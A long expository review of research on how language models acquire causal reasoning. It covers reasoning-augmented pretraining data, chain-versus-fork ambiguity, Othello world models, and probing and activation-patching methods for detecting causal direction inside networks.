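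They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, for 8 billion tokens on each of several kinds of text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on GSM8K.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of web pages, without repetition | 11.2 | 13.3 |
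| Plain paraphrases of the pages | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Pages with thoughts attached | 25.4 | 33.6 |
| Pages and thoughts, not matched to each other | 22.4 | 20.2 |

The largest increase, from 5.7% to 25.4%, mixes several effects. The plain paraphrases account for more than five points of it, although they were not meant to add reasoning. Comparing the two kinds of paraphrase gives a better estimate, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both from the same pages. Training on the versions with reasoning steps raised scores by 8.3 points on MATH and 8.7 on GSM8K compared with training on the plain ones. Even this difference may partly reflect knowledge that GPT-4o-mini added along with the reasoning.

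The last row shows that the placement of the thoughts also matters. On GSM8K, most of the advantage over plain paraphrases disappeared when the thoughts no longer accompanied the passages they explained.

### A model that writes its own missing steps

GPT-4o-mini is a much stronger model than TinyLlama, so the gains could simply reflect a good teacher. Ruan and colleagues therefore let the small model write its own thoughts, after a start on 240 million tokens of pages with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. For each chunk it wrote four candidates, and each candidate received the weight

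w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

where q(Z | X) is the probability that the model would write that thought after reading the chunk. A thought gets a high weight if it is simple and makes the chunk likely, and a lower one if the model would have produced it readily anyway. The team picked one candidate at random in proportion to these weights, trained a new model on the results, and repeated the process with the new model as the writer.

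MATH scores rose for three rounds. The models also beat controls trained on the plain pages, both with the same total number of tokens and with the same number of passes over the pages. The later gains can't come from a stronger teacher, because none was used after the start.

As a side effect, GSM8K scores from prompts with worked examples fell over the rounds, though they stayed above the controls' scores. The decline disappeared after fine-tuning on problems of this kind. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematical text had made the model worse at understanding ordinary language.

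### Reasoning throughout pretraining

Later experiments added reasoning on a larger scale. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the number 890 as an example of a correct token that is hard to learn directly. It is the answer to the problem of finding the largest whole number n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. Dividing leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900, and the largest possible n is 890. A model that sees only the problem and the answer can memorize "890" but will learn little that helps with other problems.

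Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write an expert's thoughts about each document and added them to the end. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one with the thoughts and one without. The model with the thoughts was trained on only about a third as many documents, but it scored 50.1% on GSM8K and 21.8% on MATH, compared with 19.2% and 9.1% for the other model.

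Part of this gain may come from format, because those tests require a model to write out its steps, and only one of the two models had seen written steps in every document. The gain was smaller on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no answers and no written steps, where the score rose from 66.5% to 75.0%.

Because the thoughts come after the document, they can't help the model predict the document's own hard tokens. The benefit has to come from learning to produce the thoughts, which makes the method close to training on another model's reasoning. But a larger model doesn't always write more useful thoughts. In a related experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model scored higher on six of eight tests when trained with thoughts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model than with thoughts from a 7-billion-parameter one.

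Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) asked in *Front-Loading Reasoning* whether reasoning in pretraining has effects that later training can't reproduce. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. For some models, a fifth of those tokens came from questions with reasoned answers. The next table compares the model trained without such data to the one trained with the largest and most varied set.

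| Tests of the base model | Without reasoning data | With reasoning data |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| Science and general knowledge | 47.1% | 54.4% |
| Code | 40.9% | 49.9% |
| Common sense and reading | 75.6% | 76.5% |

The advantage lasted through later training. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a model pretrained with reasoning data averaged 56.7% on a set of harder tests, against 37.9% for the model pretrained without it. Even with twice as much fine-tuning, the model without reasoning data didn't catch up with the weakest model pretrained with it.

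However, the added data was 56% maths and 17% code, all in question-and-answer format, so the experiment doesn't control for subject or format. The last row of the table is the most relevant to everyday causes, since the common-sense tests include choosing the most plausible continuation of an ordinary scene. Adding about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data raised the common-sense score by less than one point. Either models already learn about everyday causes from ordinary text about as well as they do from the added data, or mathematical reasoning doesn't help with everyday causes.

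Akter and colleagues also conclude that variety matters more than quality in pretraining, because long, careful reasoning traces from Guha and colleagues' collection raised the overall average by only 2.3 points. But the collection's 1.2 million examples would have to average 167,000 tokens each to supply 200 billion tokens without repetition. The model was almost certainly trained on them many times, which could explain much of the weaker result.

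### Does added reasoning help with ordinary text?

Most of these experiments measure success by test scores. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how well models predict ordinary web pages with nothing added. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct supplemented in different ways. They express each gain as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much real text a model would need to predict equally well without the supplement.

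With 32 paraphrases of each page, shuffled among the other documents, data efficiency was 1.48. Joining the paraphrases of a page into one long document (a "megadoc") raised it to 1.64. Splitting the page into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each piece follows from the one before gave 1.80. So added reasoning can improve a model's performance on text that doesn't contain any, but paraphrases produced much of the gain.

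Kim and colleagues doubt that the improvement comes only from the stronger writer, because it was larger when they made the trained model five times bigger. (They also note that Ruan and colleagues saw no improvement in prediction on mathematical pages.)

Que, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REER-PT*, add explanations only where a text skips something. Their software looks for sentences that are hard to predict but possible to infer from the preceding text, which rules out new names and dates. In one example, a passage moves from the hormones insulin and glucagon to liver metabolism, and the added explanation supplies the missing connection. A filter rejects explanations that reveal the next sentence.

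Adding notes to the training text comes closest to making implicit causal links explicit. The notes expanded 23 billion tokens to 42 billion, but the gains were modest: a model with 680 million parameters improved by at most 2.1 percentage points on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The notes also made the original text easier to predict, but this result is less informative because the software kept only notes that had that effect.

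### Taking the reasoning out again

*It's All Training* tests the effect of removing reasoning. Its synthetic corpus, SYNTH, contains questions, reasoning traces and answers. The team retrained a 600-million-parameter model without the traces, keeping the questions, answers and number of training tokens the same. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests barely changed, but accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. Recall of facts was almost unaffected, while scores dropped by nine points on a test of truthfulness and ten points on a test about nuclear science.

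The next table sets this result beside the two other comparisons in which one writer, or one set of writing models, produced both versions.

| Source and measure | Less explicit reasoning | More explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, MATH | 11.1% | 19.4% |
| Ruan and colleagues, GSM8K | 12.4% | 21.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, data efficiency | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| *It's All Training*, open-ended questions | 22.0% | 24.3% |
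| *It's All Training*, multiple choice | 41.8% | 42.2% |

The effect is large in mathematics and small elsewhere. It is also well below the gains that Wang and colleagues and Akter and colleagues report for maths, which suggests that format, subject and a capable writer account for part of those. (The models and tests differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

### Too little reasoning, or slow learning?

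These gains could mean that ordinary text contains too little reasoning for a model to learn from, or that it contains enough but a model learns faster when someone writes out the steps. Training on far more ordinary text should eventually produce the same gains if the second explanation is right, but should not help much if the first is.

For the ability to work through a problem, the evidence favours the second reading. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 47.0% on GSM8K, close to the 50.1% scored by Wang and colleagues' model, which was trained on 150 times less text. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Llama's corpus was not a plain sample of the web and may have included many worked maths problems. But Wang and colleagues estimate that their method reduces the text needed by a factor of three, which seems more like faster learning than filling a gap.

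Training text does seem to be short of backtracking and checking. Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked on Countdown despite its enormous corpus, and the count of mathematical pages turned up few examples of either behavior. Yet 1,000 examples were enough to bring out these habits in a smaller Llama, so the shortage may affect how readily a model backtracks and checks more than whether it can.

In all these experiments, models that could already reason wrote the added reasoning. Some of these models, such as the small ones Wang and colleagues compared, had learned from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning ability came partly from reinforcement learning. The gains from this text therefore can't show what effect the same amount of human-written reasoning would have had.

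GPT-4o-mini can supply reasoning steps that a web page leaves out. It learned to do so from text that routinely omits such steps, together with whatever OpenAI added in later training. A corpus can evidently omit much of the reasoning and still help to produce a model that fills it in.

### Removing "because"

None of these experiments specifically varied the amount of causal reasoning. *CausalBERT* (2021) added causal knowledge to a pretrained model, which then matched or beat the best results of its time on seven causal tests. But an improvement after adding causal statements doesn't show how much the model relied on those already in its training text. To measure that, researchers would have to remove the causal wording from a natural corpus and train a model on what is left. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

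Linguists have done this for grammar, using a method described in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). To test whether a model can handle "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", researchers delete every sentence whose subject contains a phrase like "of lights" from the training text. They then check whether a model trained on the rest still prefers "doesn't" to "don't". If it does, it must have worked out the rule from other sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues note that several such studies have found that models can learn from this kind of indirect evidence. In one experiment with invented words, however, models failed to do so.

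Causal wording would be much harder to remove than a single grammatical pattern because it is much more common. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports deleting 0.22% of sentences for one grammatical pattern and 0.067% for another. At the rate in the BECauSE corpus, deleting every sentence with an explicit causal link could remove up to a third of the text. A model trained on the rest might do worse simply because the text contained fewer facts about storms, drains and diseases.

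It would be better to remove the causal wording and keep the events. Software could turn "The cellar flooded because the drain was blocked" into "The drain was blocked. The cellar flooded." A control corpus would need equally heavy editing that kept the causal wording, for instance by splitting sentences at "and" or "while". Both models would then be trained on text that mentioned the same events equally often, but only the control text would state which event caused which. If the model trained without causal wording did much worse on causal questions, that would favour the recall explanation. If it did nearly as well, it must have inferred the links from the events and their order, an ability that researchers have so far tested mainly in small synthetic worlds.

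## Learning causal structure from text that does not state it

Events with a common cause are often described together, even in text that never mentions the cause. Wet streets, late trains and flooded cellars, for example, tend to appear in the same stories because rain produces all three. If keeping track of such causes improves prediction, as in the earlier example of the blocked drain, a model could learn a lot about them from text without causal wording or written-out reasoning.

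The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that what comes next depends on a hidden state of the world, s, and that the text so far matters only as evidence about s. The best possible prediction is then

p(next | text) = Σ p(next | s) p(s | text)

where the sum runs over the possible states. Let s be whether it rained last night, and suppose a mention of a wet street makes rain 90% likely. If the next sentence reports a flooded cellar 30% of the time after rain and 2% of the time otherwise, the best prediction is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 27%. If the text adds that a street-cleaning lorry has just gone past, the probability of rain might fall to 20%, and the prediction falls to about 8%. A model that gets such predictions right across many texts must either carry something equivalent to the probability of rain or have memorized a vast number of separate cases.

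*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) argues that a good predictor's internal summary of a text should encode this probability. It reports that transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, do this in simple test settings.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, tested whether such a skill carries over to new cases. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stood for a cause and the other two for its effects. Each effect matched the cause with 70%, 80% or 90% probability, depending on which of three alphabets the symbols came from. At 80%, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 about the cause, and two agreeing effects give 16 to 1.

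For one alphabet, the researchers never trained the models to predict the cause from both effects. The models still combined the evidence roughly correctly, although their predictions shifted less than they should have when the two effects agreed. They had evidently learned how to weigh evidence by training on the other alphabets.

### A chain and a fork with the same records

As with the flood and the water alarm, a model can predict well without knowing which way the causes run. Suppose a homeowner notes every night whether the drain is blocked (D), whether the cellar is flooded (F) and whether a fuse has tripped (T). Two accounts could explain the notes:

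- **Chain, D → F → T.** A blocked drain floods the cellar, and the water trips the fuse.
- **Fork, D ← F → T.** Groundwater floods the cellar, and the flood both washes mud into the drain and trips the fuse.

In the chain, the drain is blocked on half of all nights. The cellar is in the matching state (flooded if the drain is blocked, dry if it is clear) on 90% of nights, and the fuse matches the cellar on 90%. In the fork, the cellar floods on half of all nights, and the drain and the fuse each match it on 90%. The probability that all three things happen on one night is:

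chain: P(D) × P(F | D) × P(T | F) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405

fork: P(F) × P(D | F) × P(T | F) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405

The other seven combinations also have equal probabilities under the two accounts. The correlations are therefore the same: 0.8 between drain and cellar, 0.8 between cellar and fuse, and 0.64 between drain and fuse. The accounts differ only in what happens if the owner steps in and keeps the drain clear:

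| | Chain | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Floods on nights when the drain happens to be clear | 10% | 10% |
| Floods if the owner keeps the drain clear | 10% | 50% |
| Tripped fuses if the owner keeps the drain clear | 18% | 50% |

A model trained on the notes would receive the same average penalty whichever account it adopted, and a million more nights of notes would not change that. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) gives the general rule that two causal graphs are equivalent in this sense if they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders between causes that are not directly connected. The notes could therefore rule out a collider, in which the drain and the fuse are separate causes of the flood.

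Extra assumptions, for instance about the mathematical form of each effect, can make it possible to choose between causal structures that fit the data equally well. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (2024) shows that researchers who train transformers to tell cause from effect have to build suitable assumptions into the training data.

The same limit applies to the three-symbol experiment. A causal chain through the middle symbol would have produced the same data, and Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that their models could not have recovered that symbol's exact causal role. The models learned to use a hidden variable correctly without any evidence that it was a cause.

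*Words as Difference Makers* argues that the variety of text helps because training identifies which words make a difference to what follows, much as an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time. For example, a model might read about two similar cellars in the same storm, one with a blocked drain and a flood, the other with a clear drain and a dry floor. That comparison would be persuasive if the houses were otherwise alike, but nobody blocked the drains at random, and an owner who neglects a drain may neglect the gutters too. The comparison would also come out the same way in the fork, where the blocked drain and the flood share a common cause.

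### What the order of events can settle

If the notes also recorded that the drain was blocked before the water came in, they would rule out the fork. *Models with a Cause* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2026) generalizes this by proving that existing algorithms can recover a single causal model from a sequence of tokens if the sequence is in time order and meets the standard assumptions of causal discovery.

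They then tested whether transformers learn the statistical properties that these algorithms need, using sequences generated by mixtures of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the one before. Under one of these properties, Markov exchangeability, two sequences are equally probable if they start with the same symbol and contain the same transitions equally often. For example, AABA and ABAA both start with A and contain one AA, one AB and one BA. The transformers learned such properties well enough to rank sequences correctly, but they did not match the exact probabilities.

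This result concerns how tokens depend on earlier tokens, not how events in the world cause each other. Text can mention an effect before its cause, as in "The cellar flooded because the drain was blocked." The approach fits event logs better, because their entries are in the order things happened. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, use a trained next-event model to find causal links in a single sequence of events, such as a vehicle's diagnostic record.

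Nitish Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested whether language models draw the right causal conclusions from ordinary sentences about time. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 2 on text that described 100 fictional events, with names like "event12", without stating any causes. They then asked the model which events caused which.

The 7-billion-parameter model mostly learned which event the sentences mentioned first. After training on sentences like "X preceded Y", it chose the correct causal link 93% of the time when the options were worded "X causes Y", but only 2% of the time when they were worded "Y is caused by X". Larger versions did no better. Reversing the order of the events in even a tenth of the sentences made the model rely much less on word order.

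With the order of mention fully randomized, the results were mixed:

| What the sentences stated | Correct conclusion | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 76.9% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 28.7% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

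The result in the first row is weaker than it looks, because the models also tended to infer that X caused Y merely from X coming first, and larger models made this mistake more often. The third row is the strongest evidence against the inference explanation, because its sentences nearly state the cause and the model still did no better than guessing.

These models are from 2023 and were fine-tuned on events without any meaning, so their failure is weak evidence of what a current model would do. In a follow-up, Joshi and colleagues added plain statements about which events did and didn't cause others. The model became less likely to infer a cause from time order, even for pairs that the statements did not cover, and instead mostly answered that there was no causal link. A limited number of explicit causal statements can therefore change what a model infers from text that contains none.

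### Learning from other people's experiments

Pearl argued in 2018 that a system trained to fit observed data cannot get beyond association, whatever it optimizes. The usual reply is that text also reports experiments, such as pressing the test button on a water alarm. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) gives *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as an example. Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks. She then works out that eating a cake will get her into the garden whether it makes her grow or shrink, and she eats it and grows.

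To test the reply, they created a small artificial language for describing 59,049 causal models, each with four variables. Some strings reported what happened when someone set a variable to a given value, and others contained solved counterfactual questions. For 1,000 of the causal models, the transformer's training data included only the reports. It still answered counterfactual questions about those models with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the same answer.

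The transformer could not have memorized those answers. But it was trained on solved questions about the other 58,049 causal models, which demonstrated the method many times. The result therefore supports the procedure explanation as much as the inference explanation. The direction of any link was also fixed in advance, because a variable could affect only those with higher numbers. The network had to work out the strength and sign of each link, which is much easier than telling a chain from a fork.

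Causal direction did matter in the experiments in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a network only to predict an expert's recorded actions in a game with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed every round. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a target variable as large as possible.

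In the training rounds, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test rounds, D was a main influence on E. The network ran the experiments itself, discovered the new link and scored close to the maximum. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or choosing the variable most correlated with the target. So a network can learn how to find causes from records of someone else doing it, and can then find causal links that were absent from the records.

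Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. In a text game, one feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward, but the player was not told which. The player could change one of three identical objects, choose it and see whether the reward came. If painting a square pink earned nothing, the player could rule out colour.

The prompt contained four worked games in which only two of the three features earned the reward. Chinchilla could then solve games where the third feature earned it, but only if the worked games included explanations and reasoning. This is useful evidence because Chinchilla received no later training, but it doesn't show that web text alone had taught Chinchilla to experiment. The prompt demonstrated the strategy four times, and the researchers had chosen the examples that worked best.

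In a related experiment, explanations resolved an ambiguity much like that between the chain and the fork. The rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the record did not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape when these features no longer occurred together, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. A false explanation would presumably have influenced the networks just as much, so a model that learns this way depends on the explanations being right.

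### Connecting facts from separate documents

A corpus can state or imply every link in a chain without any single document containing the whole chain. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name Paris as the capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages about France mention the weather in Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use what it learned from both kinds of page.

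The homeowner's notes show why the extra step helps. Suppose some documents mention the drain and the cellar, others mention the cellar and the fuse, and none mention the drain and the fuse. A model that has to guess directly whether a blocked drain goes with a tripped fuse has nothing to go on, and might fall back on the overall rate of 50%. Going through the cellar gives the right answer:

P(T | D) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

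The steps help even if the model has learned each link imperfectly. If it estimates both links at 0.85 instead of 0.9, the result is 0.745, which is still much closer to the correct 0.82 than a guess of 0.5. Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for chains of any length, in a simplified setting where a penalty pulls every estimate towards equal probabilities.

For their main experiment, the researchers generated ten networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 links. They trained a separate transformer on a million samples from each network. Each sample listed only a few variables close together in the network, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample. The researchers then had the transformer estimate the probability of one variable in such a pair given the other, either directly or after writing out other variables that it selected.

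The transformers' answers were significantly more accurate when they wrote out other variables first, but only if the samples covered closely linked variables. With these samples, the variables they chose blocked every path between the two in question in 70% of cases. When the samples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the figure was 34%, and the transformers mostly relied on overall rates. When each sample contained nearly all the variables, writing them out did not help substantially.

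With intermediate steps, a transformer trained on local samples answered very accurately after about 120 million tokens of training. One trained on complete samples, including the 25 pairs, needed more than three times as many tokens to do equally well by answering directly.

Most web pages are local in this sense because they deal with a few closely related topics. A corpus could therefore support long causal chains even if people rarely write them out, provided the pages overlap. The samples contained no worked reasoning, but their format helped a little. Each one named a target variable first, then listed the other variables before giving the target's value, which is how a reasoned answer is laid out.

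The experiment tested association, not causation. The 0.82 in the example is correct for both the chain and the fork, so a model could learn the association between the drain and the fuse perfectly and still be wrong about whether clearing the drain would save the fuse.

### A board game learned from its moves

The board game Othello is a well-known test of whether a network can learn about a world from sequences of moves alone. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares where players placed discs, so a model must infer which discs have changed colour to predict a legal move.

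Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on such records in 2023, as Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained model and 26.2% of the time on an untrained one, so the trained model's activations contained nearly complete information about the board.

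Yuan and Søgaard trained seven types of language model on the game. The next table shows how often the models proposed an illegal move after training from scratch on computer-generated games. Each range covers all seven models.

| Training games | Next move | Next two moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 36–74% | 71–88% |
| 20,000 | 24–38% | 63–77% |
| 200,000 | 14–21% | 44–49% |
| 2 million | 8–16% | 26–36% |
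| Full set | under 0.1% | 3–6% |

With enough games, the models learned the rules almost perfectly, but even the best of them still got nearly 8% of single moves wrong after two million games. A person can learn the rules from a paragraph, so inferring them from sequences alone works here but takes far more text than an explanation would. Starting from a model already trained on ordinary language was little help with lists of squares and often made the results worse.

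Othello also avoids the problem of telling a chain from a fork, because every move is an action, the game record includes every move, and the moves completely determine the board. Diaries that mention a flooded cellar don't list everything that anyone did to the house, so it is harder to infer from them what caused the flood.

### Practice on symbols before words

A model may not need language to learn some of the skill of following a chain of steps. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic. Each example gave some premises, a goal and the steps so far, and the model had to supply the next step, such as deriving Q from "P implies Q" and "P". They then discarded everything the model had learned about individual symbols, kept the rest of the network and trained it on about 100 billion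 tokens of educational web text.

They compared it with models that had started on other symbolic data or on none:

| First stage | Perplexity on web text | Accuracy on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.09 | 76.8% |
| Balanced brackets | 11.07 | 80.3% |
| Formal logic | 11.07 | 87.4% |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A first stage of training on logic barely improved perplexity, but the model reached 80% on the tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model without a first stage. The tasks cover skills such as word forms, reading comprehension and combining several operations, but not causal reasoning. The team also kept only tasks on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage reached 80%, which may favour those models.

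The second row is a reason to be cautious about small experiments. In *Procedural Pretraining*, 2.1 million tokens of similar sorting and set exercises let a small model match its usual performance on web text with 45% less of that text. Randomly shuffling the symbols removed the benefit on simple tests of memory and arithmetic, so the structure of the exercises mattered. But that experiment used only 655 million tokens of web text. After 100 billion tokens, Cheng and colleagues found almost no advantage from such exercises. The two teams used different models and amounts of symbolic data, but the benefit seen on a small corpus may disappear on a large one.

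Logic exercises could at most make a model better at using causal facts it has read elsewhere, such as that blocked drains cause floods, since they cannot teach it those facts. If the gains arise this way, counting causal passages would miss some of the text that prepares a model to reason about causes.

### From small worlds to web text

The amount of text is probably not the main obstacle to learning this way from the web. The transformers that combined local samples needed about 120 million tokens for 100 variables, or 1.2 million per variable. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would be enough for about eight million variables. This estimate is rough because most of the words in web text are about other things, and the same event is referred to in hundreds of ways, while the artificial samples gave each variable a single name.

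A bigger problem is that writers choose what to mention. They leave out what their readers already know and report what is unusual, whereas the artificial samples dropped variables at random. A cellar that stays dry during a storm rarely makes the news, so a model that treated news reports as a fair sample would overestimate how often storms flood cellars.

Hidden common causes are harder still. In most of these experiments, the researchers either recorded every relevant variable or fixed the causal order in advance. On the web, income, age and habits affect much of what people write about health, but people often don't mention them. Lampinen and colleagues note that such confounding is a problem even for medical researchers, and that their own networks overcame it by running experiments at test time. A language model answering from memory can't run experiments, although one with access to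 tools or a laboratory sometimes can.

Unlike most of the artificial data, web text often states the direction of a cause outright. A single reliable sentence, such as "I cleared the drain in March and the cellar has been dry ever since," could separate the chain from the fork, which the homeowner's notes could never do. Models may therefore need explicit causal text more for settling directions they cannot infer from their other training text than for the number of links it states.

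## Looking for causal structure inside trained models

If a model has learned that a flood stopped a pump, rather than that the pump's failure caused the flood, something inside the network should reflect that. Researchers look for it in the activations, the numbers a network computes for each token at each layer. Probes of Othello models recovered a nearly complete board state from the activations, although the game records never describe the board.

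A probe shows whether a model's activations contain a feature such as causal direction, and an intervention shows whether the model uses it. Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, shows when the model learned it.

### The same two events with "because" and "so"

"The pump stopped because the cellar flooded" and "The pump stopped so the cellar flooded" mention the same events in the same order. One word differs, and it reverses the cause. (Without a comma before "so", the sentences have the same number of words, which makes it easier to swap activations between them.)

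A probe tested on only these two sentences could succeed by recognizing the word "because". Connectives often mark a relation unambiguously, as *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) notes. Two more sentences and a fixed question remove that shortcut:

| Sentence | Did the flood stop the pump? |
|---|---|
| The pump stopped because the cellar flooded. | Yes |
| The pump stopped so the cellar flooded. | No |
| The cellar flooded because the pump stopped. | No |
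| The cellar flooded so the pump stopped. | Yes |

Each connective now goes with one "yes" and one "no", and so does each order of mention, so a probe must use the combination of connective and order to get all four right. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can't compute that combination from separate signals for each. If a linear probe gets all four right, the model has already combined them.

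Time order is harder to separate from causation, because the cause comes first in all four cases. Sentences such as "The pump stopped after the church bells rang" can help. If a probe trained on the table labels the bells as the cause, it is probably detecting which event came first.

### Training a probe and a control

To build a probe for causal direction, researchers would take these steps:

1. Write several hundred sets of four sentences like those in the table, each about a different pair of events.
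2. Run every sentence and its question through the model, and save the activations at the last token of the question for each layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict "yes" or "no" from one layer's activations, without changing the model.
4. Test the classifier on events that it didn't see in training.

High accuracy can still mislead, since a probe with enough capacity can score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on a task with no linguistic content. They studied parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, such as 17 for "drain", which a probe could learn only by memorizing words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

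| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good without the control, which measures how much the neural network can memorize. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such controls are too unlike language. For instance, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label.

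A control is often more informative when it targets a likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on activations from written-out reasoning, where a probe might succeed by detecting only how far along the reasoning was. Its control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 real probes outperformed their controls. A similar control for causal direction could shuffle the labels among sentences with the same connective and order of mention.

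A probe finds a correlation between a model's activations and a property, but the model may not use that correlation. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) contrasts probing with changing the activations and checking whether the next token changes.

### Swapping an activation

The most common intervention is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. With the first two sentences in the table, it works as follows:

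1. Run the "because" sentence with its question, and record the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". Suppose this is +3, which makes "Yes" about 20 times as probable as "No".
2. Do the same with the "so" sentence. Suppose the result is −2.
3. Run the "because" sentence again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the activation from the "so" run.
4. Record the new difference. Suppose it is −1.

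The patch has moved the answer by this share of the distance between the two runs:

(−1 − 3) / (−2 − 3) = 0.8

A value near 1 means the copied activation carries most of what separates the two sentences, and a value near 0 means it carries almost none. A large effect at the last token in a middle layer is more informative than one at the connective in the first layer, where patching does little more than replace one word with another. The middle-layer effect shows that information about the connective has already reached the position where the model produces its answer.

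Researchers can also remove a single direction from an activation h. If w is a unit vector along the direction a probe has found, the new activation is h − (h·w)w. A model that relied on that direction should do worse at telling the two sentences apart. Removing a random direction instead gives a baseline for how much any such change hurts performance.

### "So", "yet" and "because" inside small models

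In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) patched two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in "so" and "yet", and the models had to fill a gap with "able" or "unable". If someone studied hard, for example, the correct word before "to pass" was "able" after "so" and "unable" after "yet". They also included verb phrases like "breaks rules", which reverse the pattern, so that a model couldn't rely on the connective alone. Without worked examples, Llama had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80.

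In Llama's early and middle layers, patching the connective could flip the answer. Patching the last token flipped it at around layer 15 of 32. The model therefore appears to process the relation at the connective, pass it to the end of the prompt and determine the answer about halfway through the network. Probes reached near-perfect accuracy on some parts of layer 3, but this early success calls for caution because the word "so" is enough to predict the answer for simple sentences with positive verbs.

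The study compares an expected result with an unexpected one, which isn't the same as telling cause from effect. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, come closer to the minimal pair, because their replacements include "so" for "because" and the reverse. They gave GPT-2 medium the start of a passage, a connective and two possible endings. If the passage starts with "Bob is hungry", the right ending is that he goes to the canteen when the connective is "so", and that the canteen is closed when it is "but".

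They then looked for the smallest set of connections between the network's parts that could restore the original choice when patched. About 200 connections recovered around 90% of the full model's preference, averaged over 13 relations between clauses. Random sets of up to 200 recovered almost nothing, and a set known to handle an unrelated task levelled off at about 50%. Recovery was weaker for the two causal relations, which also seemed harder for the model.

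Any two relations had 80 to 120 of their 200 connections in common. Many of the connections that handle "because" therefore also handle connectives such as "however" and "for example". The team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the task, and it still got about 20% of the cases wrong, so the results don't show exactly what pretraining alone taught it.

### Causal direction and spoken answers

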